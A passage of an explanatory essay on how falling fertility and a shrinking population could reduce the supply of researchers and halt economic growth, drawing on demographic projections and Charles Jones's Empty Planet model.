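Smaller generations also make the research workforce older. Clancy shows in *Age and the Impact of Innovations* that the share of employed American scientists and engineers with PhDs who were aged 55 to 75 grew between 1993 and 2019. Cui and colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists and found that with age they combine existing ideas in more original ways but less often displace old ideas with new ones, as Steimer reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (2026). Cui's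 team judges displacement by whether later papers cite a scientist's work without citing its sources. Critics dispute that measure, for example in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), so the harm from an older workforce is less certain than the loss of research years.

Narrow expertise could become a bigger problem as the number of researchers falls. In Benjamin Jones's model, researchers spread out to cover all of knowledge, so an inventor can always find the right partner. Hoff and Mazor found Faggin, but when there are fewer researchers and each covers less, it is more likely that nobody has the missing skill.

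## How far population could fall and what could make it rise again

In 2026, probably for the first time, people worldwide are having too few children to replace themselves. In their working paper *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) point out that no war or pandemic ever had this effect. If they are right, the population that supplies researchers will start to shrink about thirty years sooner than the United Nations expects.

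### World fertility in 2026

World fertility is now very close to the global replacement rate of about 2.2 children per woman. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists estimates of world fertility of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau.

With numbers this close, nobody can be sure when global fertility fell below replacement, or even that it has. Many poor countries don't register every birth, so statisticians have to estimate the total. If they overestimate births by just 2 percent, a true rate of 2.20 looks like about 2.25. But the supply of researchers depends much more on how far fertility keeps falling than on the exact year it fell below replacement.

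In its latest projections, published in 2024, the United Nations gave an 80 percent chance that population would peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Its central projection is that population will peak at 10.3 billion and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Other forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak, including the Global Burden of Disease project, a health research programme that published *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* in 2020.

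| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| Global Burden of Disease, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion | about 2056 |

Recent births favour the lower projections. In 37 countries with new data, births were about 1.65 million, or 9.3 percent, below the United Nations projection, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Those countries have only about an eighth of the world's births, so the shortfall elsewhere may be smaller. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) forecasts 15 years ahead and falls between the older forecasts, with more countries below 1.5 children per woman than the United Nations projects but fewer below 1.3 than the Global Burden of Disease project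 does.

Low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. Colombia's rate is 1.06, Iran's 1.44 and Turkey's 1.48, all below the American rate, according to Fernández-Villaverde's figures, cited in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* (2025). Africa still averages 4.1, ranging from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines*.

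Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also split each country's fertility since 1950 into a part that moves with the rest of the world and a part of its own. The common part peaked in 1978. Today the decline comes from the separate national trends, of which 219 out of 236 point downwards and none is levelling off. The decline is therefore unlikely to come from a single worldwide shock that will soon pass. But if one cause reached different countries at different times, it could look like many national causes in their results. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) offers some support for this possibility, finding that countries were more likely to begin their fertility decline once culturally and geographically close countries had done so, whatever their income.

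### Why people have fewer children

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits such a widespread decline in fertility. Expensive housing, for example, makes renters poorer but owners richer, so it could lower or raise fertility. They think smartphones are speeding up the decline more than causing it. That leaves changes in preferences and social norms, an explanation they accept "more by elimination than by conviction."

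They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and puts people without children at little disadvantage. People now advance through large organisations and formal credentials. A third child means another long education to pay for and more time away from a career, while someone without children can still count on a salary and a pension. Women's position outside the home has also changed more than what men do inside it.

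Small changes in these costs can have large effects, because women can only have whole numbers of children. For example, if one woman in a group of ten has no children, two have one, five have two and two have three, they average 1.8. If the two women with three children had two instead, one of the women with two had only one, and another of the women with two had none, the average would drop to 1.3, though the other six women would have as many children as before.

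How much of the decline comes from childlessness is disputed. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), Geruso and Spears compared women born in 1956 with women born in 1976 in countries with good records, and attributed 37 percent of the fall in fertility to childlessness and the rest to smaller families among mothers. Geruso and Spears add that in many places fertility would be below replacement even if only mothers were counted. In Japan, however, childlessness accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The share of women without children there rose from 15 percent of those born in 1959 to 27 percent of those born in 1979.

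Childlessness may also matter more among younger women. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* reports Kearney and Levine's finding that, in the rich countries they studied, close to half or more of the youngest women were still childless at 30. Some of these women will have children later.

Careers cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) point out that fertility in India has fallen to about 2.0 although women there still start families young and relatively few have paid work. They suggest that Indian parents want to invest more in fewer children. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) studied the decline in the number of children people intend to have. The largest contributor was that fewer people believe a man or woman needs children to lead a fulfilled life, and this mattered most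 among less-educated women.

East Asia faces additional pressures on fertility, according to Revista Idees, because few people there have children outside marriage, parents compete hard over education, and wives do much of the housework. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that fertility will stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain even 1.8.

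*Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) rules out a market remedy because births don't respond to scarcity the way crops do. When a wheat shortage drives up the price, farmers plant more. But when workers become scarce and wages rise, parents give up more income by staying at home with children. Only the parents pay for a child's upbringing, even though everyone benefits if that child grows up to invent a vaccine.

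### The arithmetic of decline

A population with constant low fertility shrinks by the same proportion in every generation:

share remaining = (fertility rate ÷ replacement rate)^(years ÷ length of a generation)

The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes two of Fernández-Villaverde's examples. At a fertility rate of 1.56, each generation is 76 percent the size of the last, and about 40 percent of the population remains after a century. At 0.75, those figures are 37 percent and about 3.5 percent. Both examples fit a generation of 30 years and a replacement rate of 2.05, which is reasonable where hardly any children die. The table adds two other rates on the same assumptions.

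| Fertility rate | Next generation's size | Time to halve | Left after 100 years | Left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 88% | 160 years | 65% | 42% |
| 1.56 | 76% | 76 years | 40% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 59% | 39 years | 17% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 21 years | 3.5% | 0.1% |

All four fertility rates are low, but a country at 1.8 has more than a century to adjust before its population halves, while a country at 0.75 has about 20 years.

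The formula describes a population whose age structure has settled down. In real populations, population momentum delays the decline. A growing country might have 50 grandparents, 75 parents and 100 children, or 225 people in all. Suppose fertility then drops, so that each new generation is 80 percent the size of the last. A generation later, the original grandparents have died, and the country has 75 grandparents, 100 parents and 80 children. The population has risen to 255 even though fertility is below replacement. It then falls to 244 and, a generation after that, to 195. South Korea's fertility dropped below replacement in the 1980s, but its population did not start to fall until about 2020.

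Momentum also delays a recovery. If fertility in the imaginary country returned to replacement when the population was 195, made up of 80 grandparents, 64 parents and 51 children, the next generations would also have 51 people each, so the total would keep falling until it settled at 153.

The number of young researchers will peak well before the population does. The United Nations estimates that yearly births peaked in 2014, so the number of people turning 25 should peak around 2039. After that, the number of new researchers can grow only if a larger share of young people go into research.

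### How far the population could fall

Spears and Geruso's book *After the Spike* (2025) takes its name from a graph of world population, which shoots up over a few centuries and may come down as fast. The Dangerous Economist (2025), citing the book, reports that if the whole world adopted the American fertility rate of 1.6, population would peak at 10.2 billion in 2080 and then decline without settling at a lower level such as 4 or 2 billion.

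In a 2024 paper, Spears and colleagues follow United Nations projections to 2100, then assume that every country's fertility moves gradually to one long-run rate. If that rate is 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, the world's population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. If it is 1.66, the American rate in 2020, about 26 billion more people will ever be born, compared with 120 billion so far. Longer lives barely change these results, because most of the added years come after people have had their children.

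These calculations show what would follow from a given fertility rate, and Spears and colleagues state that they are not predictions. They cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 percent chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2250. Population may fall sooner than they calculate, because they follow the United Nations projections for the rest of this century and recent births have been below those projections.

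An ageing population would also leave fewer people free to do research. At a long-run fertility rate of 1.2 children per woman, there would be three people over 65 for every two of working age, three times the ratio in Japan in 2019. Many of those still working would have to look after the old, unless people retired much later or machines took over the care.

If fertility only returned to replacement, the population would level off below its old size, and growing back would take several generations of fertility above replacement. If fertility starts to return to replacement in 2125, the population settles at about 8 billion. If it starts in 2175, the population could settle at only 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility went first. In the central case, each year of delay makes the final population 0.7 percent smaller. In an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper* (2023), Spears and Geruso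 add that a small population might not survive a disaster that a larger one could.

### What governments have achieved

No country with very low fertility has found a policy that lastingly restores it to the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman. *Sex, Drugs and Economics*, citing Geruso and Spears's article, reports that the average number of children women had over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, and that no later generation in any of them has returned to 2.1.

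Pronatal policies can look much more successful than they are. Geruso and Spears explain that these policies can have a large effect on yearly births without much changing how many children women eventually have. Suppose a government offers a bonus to young parents, and over five years couples gradually shift to having their children one year earlier. Six years' worth of babies arrive in five years, so the yearly rate is 20 percent higher during that time. The rate then drops back, and no woman has had an extra child.

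Romania's communist government went much further than bonuses, banning abortion and making modern contraception almost impossible to get. Yearly fertility jumped briefly, but women's lifetime fertility did not change.

Changes in when women have children can also make fertility appear to recover. Of 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 children per woman by 2006, 40 later saw a rise of at least 0.2, according to *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*. Much of that rise happened because the trend toward later births slowed. In 32 of the 40, fertility has since fallen back below 1.5.

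Singapore has set aside nearly S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) for marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025, a record low. The incentives may still have helped, since nobody knows how low the rate would have gone without them.

Governments have had more success reducing births than raising them. In the 1970s, China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign pressed rural couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Babiarz and colleagues estimate that it lowered fertility by almost one child per woman, about 30 percent of the country's decline before 1980. But fertility was already falling, and the campaign used severe penalties. It also led to about 180,000 missing girls, because some parents who wanted a son neglected or killed their daughters.

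The historical record from the 24 countries covers only women born up to the 1970s or so, because lifetime births can't be counted until women finish having children. The countries also influence each other, so they are not independent tests. And lifetime fertility does sometimes rise. American women born in 1978 had 2.20 children on average, compared with 1.99 for those born in 1958. But that rise began close to replacement level, and yearly American fertility has since dropped to about 1.6.

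A policy could be worthwhile even if it didn't raise fertility to the replacement level. If it permanently raised fertility from 1.4 to 1.6, the population would still shrink, but it would take about 84 years to halve instead of 55. That would give other remedies about three more decades to work.

### Groups that keep having large families

Some small groups still have large families, and if their children do the same, these groups will make up more and more of humanity. How fast a group grows depends on how many of its children stay:

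growth per generation = children per woman × share who stay ÷ replacement rate

If women in a group have five children each on average and 88 percent of those children stay in the group, it roughly doubles every generation. If fewer than 42 percent stay, it shrinks even at that birth rate.

Suppose such a group starts as 1 percent of a population, and each generation the group doubles while the rest of the population shrinks by a quarter. The total falls to just under half its starting size after four generations. By then the group is a third of the population, and its growth outweighs the decline of the rest. After seven generations, or about 200 years, the population is 40 percent larger than at the start.

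Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known version of this argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks fertility falls because a worldwide elite culture, spread through mass media, gives people more credit for professional success than for raising children. As countries get richer and more connected, more people adopt its norms. He calculates that humanity would last about another 1,600 years if the population halved every two generations. He thinks it more likely that selection will reverse the decline before then. In his view, the groups that grow will be those that have many children and keep them away from the dominant culture, since a group that loses most of its young people gains little from high fertility. Traditional religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) come closest to this today.

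Almost all Amish descend from about 200 founders in the eighteenth century. Henry Harpending, an anthropologist, and Gregory Cochran, a physicist, put their number at about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013. That is a continuous growth rate of roughly 4.3 percent a year, which doubled the population every 16 years. At the same pace, the Amish would outnumber today's Americans before 2180 and reach 8 billion around 2250. A century later there would be some 600 billion, which is absurd, so something must slow their growth.

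Land is one likely limit on Amish growth. The Amish have traditionally farmed, and they spread mainly by founding new settlements, but farmland is getting harder for them to find and afford. Their older settlements grow less than a quarter as fast as those founded since 2000. The Amish groups with the fewest farmers also have the fewest children and lose the most members.

Families in Amish and similar communities have also become smaller. They had eight to ten children early in the twentieth century, and estimates now range from about five to a little over six. If Amish families had four children, and three quarters of those children stayed in the community, the Amish population would take nearly 60 years to double instead of 16.

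So far, defection has fallen. Between 18 and 24 percent of young Amish used to leave, but more recently 10 to 15 percent have. Harpending and Cochran think selection explains the decline, because in every generation the people least suited to Amish life leave and those who stay pass on the traits that made them stay. But the outside world may instead have become less attractive to young Amish. And if selection favors conformity rather than a wish for children, Amish families could shrink quickly once the community's norms changed.

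Such extrapolations can fail badly, as other religious groups show. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed growth of 30 percent a decade. Membership grew by only 18 percent between 2010 and 2020, and the number of new children on the church's records fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. Religious families in Europe and America have had more children than secular ones for generations, probably centuries, yet the secular share of the population has grown because so many of those children left religion.

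The Haredim are a stronger case than the Amish. In Israel they have averaged about 6.5 children per woman for the past decade, and their fertility has shown no clear trend over forty years, even as more of them took jobs and began to use the internet. They also prefer cities, so they don't need farmland.

Both groups are still tiny, with about 2 million Haredim and under half a million Amish and members of similar churches. Together they make up about 0.03 percent of humanity. If they doubled every generation while everyone else shrank by a quarter, they would become the majority in about 250 years. If they tripled, it would take about 175. That is a long time for their birth rates and loyalty to last, especially once they become too numerous to live apart from everyone else.

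### How slowly inherited differences act

Selection can also work within the general population. Before reliable contraception, people who had little desire for children often had many anyway. Today people who strongly want children have more of them, and if that desire partly runs in families, it should spread.

The speed depends on how much family sizes differ and how much of the difference children inherit, through genes or upbringing. Of the ten women who averaged 1.3 children after the decline, two had none, three had one and five had two. Their 13 children come mostly from the larger families, so the average child's mother has about 1.8 children, roughly 0.5 more than the average woman. If the children inherited all of that difference, fertility would rise by about 0.5 in one generation. If they inherited a fifth of it, fertility would rise by about 0.1 per generation, and the return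 to 2.1 would take eight or nine generations, or about 250 years. If they inherited a twentieth, it would take about a thousand years.

Other influences can easily overwhelm a change of 0.1 per generation. World fertility has fallen from about 5 births per woman to a little over 2 since 1950. Spears and colleagues cite Vogl, who found in 2020 that the similarity between parents' and children's family sizes is too weak to raise overall fertility by a meaningful amount. French fertility began to fall in the eighteenth century, so such selection has had longer to act there than in most countries, but the rate is still below replacement. Hanson counts fast genetic evolution among the "faint hopes."

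This kind of selection would still be hard to stop if everything else stayed the same for long enough. It is therefore a reason to doubt that low fertility will lead to extinction, but it would do little to increase the supply of researchers over the next two centuries.

### Whether a recovered population would do research

More people would lead to more ideas only if enough of them did research. If the Amish repopulated the earth without changing their way of life, there would be very little research, since they reject much modern technology and their children may leave school before 16.

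This is also why Hanson worries about the recovery he expects, in which the winning groups might keep up their numbers by shutting out the culture that now produces most science. He would like that culture to encourage new groups that experiment with marriage and parenting but otherwise keep its values. He doubts it will become tolerant enough to do so.

The people who leave such groups could keep research going. Suppose again that women in the group have five children each, that 12 percent of those children leave, and that the outside population would otherwise shrink by a quarter every generation. The number of leavers grows with the group, so the outside population eventually grows at the same rate, with about one outsider for every five members. In a world of 8 billion, more than a billion people would live outside the group, and they could support universities and laboratories much as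 people do now. This works only if the group lets people go and gives them enough schooling to catch up. A group that kept more of its young people would grow faster and leave fewer researchers outside.

The groups may also change as they grow. Among the Haredim in Israel, more girls now take the school-leaving exams and go on to university, though the share of boys taking the exams has stayed flat. A group that makes up half a country can't rely on others for its doctors and engineers as easily as a small minority can. But the education and careers that produce researchers may lead to smaller families, as they have elsewhere, which would stall the recovery.

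A recovery through inherited differences in the general population would avoid much of this problem, because people who wanted more children could still send them to ordinary schools and universities. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than others in the same country, and think very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility. If so, the number of potential researchers would fall more slowly than the population, though fertility would stay below replacement even in those countries.

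## How a shrinking population brings growth to a stop in economic models

A population that shrinks by the same percentage every year can do only a limited total amount of research, however long it survives. Earlier growth models, including Charles Jones's own, had assumed a constant or growing population. Jones put a shrinking population into them and found the Empty Planet result: because total research is limited, living standards level off while the population dwindles.

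He worked through one version in which ideas never get harder to find and another in which they do. Growth stops in both, but at a much lower level of income in the second. In his main example the population falls by 1 percent a year, which corresponds to a long-run fertility rate of about 1.5 children per woman.

### If ideas do not get harder to find

In the simpler version, everyone has a small chance of producing an idea in the course of ordinary work. The number of researchers is then just the population, N, and technology grows in proportion to it:

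growth of A = α × N

If the population is constant, growth stays steady forever. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, so does the growth rate. A growth rate that starts at 1 percent falls to 0.99 percent after one year, 0.98 percent after two and about 0.37 percent after a century.

Suppose today's population does one unit of research a year. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, it does 0.99 units the next year, about 0.98 the year after, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the total is only 100 units, as much as today's population would do in a century. If research at today's scale raises income by 1 percent a year, income never exceeds about 2.7 times its current level.

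Jones's formula for the final level of income is:

y* = y0 × e^(g/η)

Here y0 is income today, g is its growth rate today, η (eta) is the rate at which the population shrinks, and e is about 2.718. If g and η are both 1 percent, income levels off at 2.7 times today's. If the population shrinks by only 0.5 percent a year, future research adds up to 200 years' worth at today's pace, and income levels off at 7.4 times today's.

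Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, counts research in person-years instead. In his baseline model, technology depends only on the total number of years people have lived, regardless of when they lived them. A population of 10 billion that shrinks by 1 percent a year has about a trillion person-years left, or some 12.5 billion lifetimes of 80 years.

### If ideas get harder to find

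In the semi-endogenous version, growth falls for two reasons. There are fewer researchers every year, and each of them adds less because the level of technology is higher. Jones uses the idea production function with its two exponents, β for the growing difficulty of research and λ for how much extra researchers add at any one time. The final level of income becomes:

y* = y0 × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

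When A measures TFP, γ (gamma) is λ divided by β. It describes how strongly population growth drives income growth in the long run. If γ is 1/3 and the population grows by 3 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by 1 percent a year.

Jones takes two pairs of values from the evidence on research productivity. If β is 3 and λ is 1, then γ is 1/3. With g and η at 1 percent, the bracket equals 4, and its cube root is 1.59. If β is 2 and λ is 3/4, the result is 1.91. Income therefore levels off about 60 to 90 percent above today's, compared with 170 percent if ideas do not get harder to find.

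A constant population would also reach 1.59 times today's income, after exactly 100 years, because it would by then have done as much research as the shrinking population ever will. Its income would then keep growing slowly. If λ is 3/4, the shrinking population loses a little less, because a smaller group of researchers duplicates less work, and its total future research effort equals 133 years at today's rate.

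Starting from faster growth raises final income much less if ideas get harder to find. When Jones starts with 2 percent growth instead of 1 percent in his slides, income levels off at 7.4 times today's level if ideas do not get harder to find, but at only 1.9 times if they do.

The value of β matters more. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 in their working paper and at 3.1 in the published version. With a β of 3.1, income would stop growing at 1.58 times today's level. If the whole economy were like computer chips, with a β of 0.2, income would stop growing at 2.5 times today's level, and people in the average country would live as people in rich countries do now.

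### How long growth takes to fade

The table shows both versions with initial growth of 1 percent and a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year. The last two columns use β = 3 and λ = 1.

| Years | Population left | Growth, ideas no harder | Income, ideas no harder | Growth, ideas harder | Income, ideas harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.61% | 1.5 | 0.28% | 1.3 |
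| 100 | 37% | 0.37% | 1.9 | 0.13% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 14% | 0.14% | 2.4 | 0.04% | 1.5 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 2.7 | 0% | 1.6 |

Jones measures how fast growth fades by a half-life, the time technology takes to get halfway from today's level to its final one. His article gives 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find and around 250 years if they do not. The formulas in his appendix yield these figures only if the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, but the rest of his example uses 1 percent. At 1 percent, the same formulas give about 49 to 73 years if ideas get harder to find and 97 years if they do not. Growth therefore fades nearly twice as fast as the article suggests in the first case and more than twice as fast in the second.

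The half-life also makes the slowdown look more abrupt than it would feel. If ideas get harder to find, growth takes roughly 120 to 165 years to fall to 0.1 percent a year, counting from when the population is already shrinking by 1 percent a year. Even if the population were shrinking that fast as early as the 2050s, when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak, growth would not nearly halt until the late twenty-second century.

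### Why a late correction might not restore growth

Up to this point the population shrinks by assumption. Jones then lets parents choose how to divide their time between work and raising children. They have children because they love them, and they consider the earnings they give up. But they ignore the ideas a child might have, since nearly all of that benefit goes to strangers. An ideal planner who cared about the same things as the parents but also counted those ideas would therefore want them to have more children.

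In Jones's numerical example, people spend an eighth of their time on children and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. The planner would raise that share to 46 percent, which means nearly four times as many births. The population would then grow by 1.16 percent a year and income by 0.43 percent. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos. It could not last on Earth, because a population growing at that pace becomes about 100,000 times as large within a thousand years.

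If the planner takes over early enough, the economy moves towards this growing path. If the planner takes over too late, even the best policy leads back to a shrinking population. The reason lies in the ratio of knowledge to people:

x = A^β ÷ N^λ

Technology grows at the rate 1/x, so growth is 1 percent when x is 100. While the population shrinks, knowledge keeps growing, so x rises. As it does, one more person's ideas add less in proportion to existing knowledge. The planner then has less reason to want extra births, and eventually values children only as much as their parents do.

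In the example, the turning point comes when x passes about 1,020 and TFP growth drops below 0.1 percent a year. A planner who took over just after that would still raise the number of births, but not by enough to stop the ratio from rising, and population growth would eventually turn negative again. From then on, income would rise only another 31 percent, however long people survived.

In Jones's equations, if TFP growth starts at 1 percent, x takes about 240 years to reach the turning point, and by then the population has fallen to 30 percent of its original size. A government that raised fertility within the next century would do so well before the turning point.

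"Trap" is also slightly misleading, because people could still have large families after the turning point, and growth would eventually pick up. The planner chooses not to do this because the benefit no longer seems worth the time spent on children. The result therefore depends on tastes that nobody can measure well. When Jones assumes that people care less about having more descendants as they get richer, the planner may prefer the shrinking population from the beginning, unless ideas matter more for income than he estimates. He also points out that economists have no agreed way to compare futures in which different numbers of people exist.

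Kuruc disputes that a smaller population makes anyone poorer in the sense that matters. Suppose finding a cure for a disease takes another 500 billion person-years. A population of 10 billion would find it in 50 years and a population of 5 billion in 100. People live the same number of person-years without the cure in both cases, because a smaller population delays both the discovery and the people who would use it. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, a smaller population might even leave each person better off, because the same number of person-years, spread over a longer period, would yield more discoveries.

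This changes why the Empty Planet is bad, but growth still stops. A population that dwindles away lives a limited number of person-years in total, so it never makes the discoveries that would take more person-years than that. On Kuruc's account, the loss is the people who never live, including all those who would have had better technology.

A government might also delay because the benefits of higher fertility would come late. *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil, 2026) finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades. Children need years of care and schooling before they can produce new ideas, and most of the voters who supported them would not live to see those ideas.

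### Whether more of the remaining people could do research

Jones's basic model keeps the share of people who produce ideas constant. This share has risen for decades, and most people in the world still have little chance to become researchers. Many who could have been good chemists or engineers grow up without a decent secondary school, or in places where women seldom have scientific careers. If more of them could do research, the number of researchers could rise while the population fell.

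Better schools and universities could draw on this untapped talent. Tripling the share of people who do research would cancel the effect of about 110 years of population decline at 1 percent a year, and a tenfold rise would cancel about 230 years. With β = 3 and λ = 1, an immediate tripling would raise the final level of income from 1.6 to 2.2 times today's, and an immediate tenfold rise would raise it to 3.1 times.

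The final level rises much less than the number of researchers because the added researchers soon use up the easier discoveries. Raising the share of people who do research also only delays the end of growth, since that share cannot rise for ever.

Jones notes that ideas spread across borders, so growth depends on the population of the countries that produce them. This makes it more urgent to draw on untapped talent, because fertility fell early in many of the countries that now do most research. If research stayed in those countries, the supply of researchers could start to shrink before the world's population does. If research instead spreads to India and Africa, the supply could keep growing after the world's population has peaked. Continued migration to cities would also delay the stagnation if people there produce more ideas per person than people elsewhere.

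The share could also fall. Jones cites a 2017 model by Sasaki and Hoshida in which people leave research as the population shrinks, until technological progress stops. Similarly, in Paul Romer's 1990 model, a small enough population has too few customers to make research profitable. Kuruc argues that this worry is misplaced because a smaller market reduces the profit from going into business with an existing idea as well as from inventing something, so the choice between the two need not change. None of these models includes the possibility that a shortage of workers might encourage invention.

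### Whether people could lose what they already know

The Empty Planet result assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones points out that if knowledge disappeared at a constant rate, living standards in his model would fall instead of levelling off.

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, model an economy with forgetting, machines and spending on research. In the normal case, the economy settles on a steady path and knowledge shrinks along with the population. In the special case closest to Jones's equation, with a β of 3 and a λ of 1, a population decline of 1 percent a year eventually reduces technology by a third of a percent a year, which halves it about every 210 years. If people forget more slowly than that, technology declines only as fast as they forget.

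When the population is falling, knowledge can keep growing on a steady path only if each advance raises output, and with it research budgets, enough to fund a great deal of further research. But in the model of Le Van and colleagues, such a path is unstable, so a small disturbance would push the economy off it.

Forgetting also changes the outlook for a constant population, which in Jones's model keeps getting richer without limit. If knowledge is gradually lost, all of a constant population's research eventually goes into replacing what it loses, and technology stops improving. A country at exactly replacement fertility would then stagnate too, though at a fixed level instead of a declining one.

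Hardly anyone has measured how fast knowledge disappears. Jones thinks the loss may not be a serious problem while living standards are still rising, because people would keep good ways of storing what they know. Kuruc tries plausible rates of loss and concludes that forgetting probably matters less than the duplication of research. But records don't preserve every skill. An engineer can read how a chip factory worked and still be unable to run one, and as the population shrinks, such skills depend on fewer people.

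### Whether income could rise as people die off

A shrinking population might get richer even without new ideas, because each person inherits more machines and buildings. In Sasaki and Hoshida's model, this makes income per person grow for ever, but they assume that machines never wear out.

Jones shows that if the population shrinks faster than machines wear out, the number of machines per person keeps rising. If machines wear out faster, the shrinking workforce has to keep replacing them, and the number per person settles at a constant level. Populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year or less, while machines and buildings lose at least 3 to 5 percent of their value, so growth from adding machines per person ends.

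When a population starts to shrink, income per person still gets a one-off boost, because a country that no longer needs to equip extra workers can give each worker more machines. Suppose population growth falls from 1 percent a year to minus 1 percent and the country keeps saving the same share of its income. If machines wear out at 5 percent a year and a third of income goes to capital, income per person ends up about 22 percent higher than it would otherwise be. That is substantial compared with a final rise of 60 to 90 percent from ideas, and it is one reason lower fertility can raise living standards for a time.

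Land and minerals do not wear out as machines do, but having more of them per person raises income only up to a limit when people and resources are poor substitutes for each other. Jones asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe with a whole planet of land and resources would have an extremely high income. She would not, because one person can work only so much land. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) models both ideas and natural resources, and finds that a smaller population loses more from having fewer ideas than it gains from having more natural resources per person.

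Education offers a more promising way for income to keep rising. In *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022) replace population in Jones's equation with total human capital, which is population multiplied by average skill. American human capital per person grew by about 0.53 percent a year over the 70 years they examine. If that continues while the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, total human capital still falls and technology levels off at about 2.2 times today's level. But output per person continues to grow by 0.53 percent a year, doubling every 130 years, because people keep getting more skilled.

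If the population shrinks more slowly than skill per person rises, technology keeps improving indefinitely. If the population fell by 0.5 percent a year, the rate in Jones's example in which people choose how many children to have, total human capital would still grow by about 0.03 percent a year. With a β of 3, that would eventually raise technology by only about 0.01 percent a year, which is practically a halt, so nearly all the growth would come from rising skill.

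Avoiding stagnation therefore depends on whether skill can increase forever. At 0.53 percent a year, the average person would be about 14 times as skilled in 500 years as today. Much of the past increase came from longer schooling, which cannot keep lengthening indefinitely. Jones argues that 16 years of school will most likely bring each generation to about the same high level of skill. For skill to rise steadily, those 16 years would have to teach each generation more than the last, and he finds no sign of this in earnings data. Boikos and colleagues leave the possibility of an upper limit on human capital to later work. If there is a limit, their model still ends in stagnation, but later and at a higher income.

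Boikos and colleagues add that smaller classes might help each child learn more as the population shrinks. The studies they cite find only a modest benefit, with a reduction from 25 pupils to 15 typically raising achievement by an effect size of 0.1 to 0.2. A shrinking country may close schools and train fewer teachers, which would leave classes as large as before. In the model in *Human Capital-based Growth with Depopulation and Class-size Effects* (Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues, 2024), the strength of the class-size effect determines whether a falling population speeds up or slows long-run growth.

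### Whether the decline has to last for ever

The Empty Planet result holds only if the population never stops shrinking. A population of 10 billion that fell by 1 percent a year would be down to a million people after about 920 years and to a single person after about 2,300. The trend would probably change before then. Groups with large families might come to make up most of the population, or, as Jones suggests, medicine might reduce deaths so far that even a few births would make the population grow.

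But most of the loss of growth happens long before the population nears zero. In Jones's example, half of future research takes place in the first 69 years and 90 percent in the first 230, when the population has fallen to a tenth of its original size. If the population then stayed constant, living standards in the version with a β of 3 and a λ of 1 could again rise without limit, so the Empty Planet result would no longer hold. But income would grow by only 22 percent over the next thousand years.

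Renewed population growth would end the stagnation, but slowly. If the population began to grow by 1 percent a year from that low point, technological growth would take about 160 years to return to 0.1 percent a year and would eventually settle at a third of a percent. At first, there would be too few researchers to add much to the stock of knowledge that a far larger population had built.

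## Whether a shortage of workers speeds up invention

The models in which a shrinking population ends growth leave out one way economies might adjust. When workers become scarce, firms have more reason to replace them with machines, and demand for those machines might speed up invention. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest evidence for this so far, finding that places with fewer births later produced more per working-age adult, with no clear fall in total output.

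### Why scarce workers might encourage automation

Suppose a packing machine costs slightly more per year than the two workers it would replace. A warehouse has no reason to buy it. If packers become scarce and their wages rise by a quarter, the machine becomes cheaper than the workers. More warehouses then want one, so engineers have more reason to design better models.

Historians have used this argument to explain past growth. Habakkuk proposed in 1962 that nineteenth-century America took up labour-saving technology faster than Britain because workers were scarcer there. More recently, Clemens and colleagues found that American farms adopted more machinery after the government stopped admitting temporary workers from Mexico.

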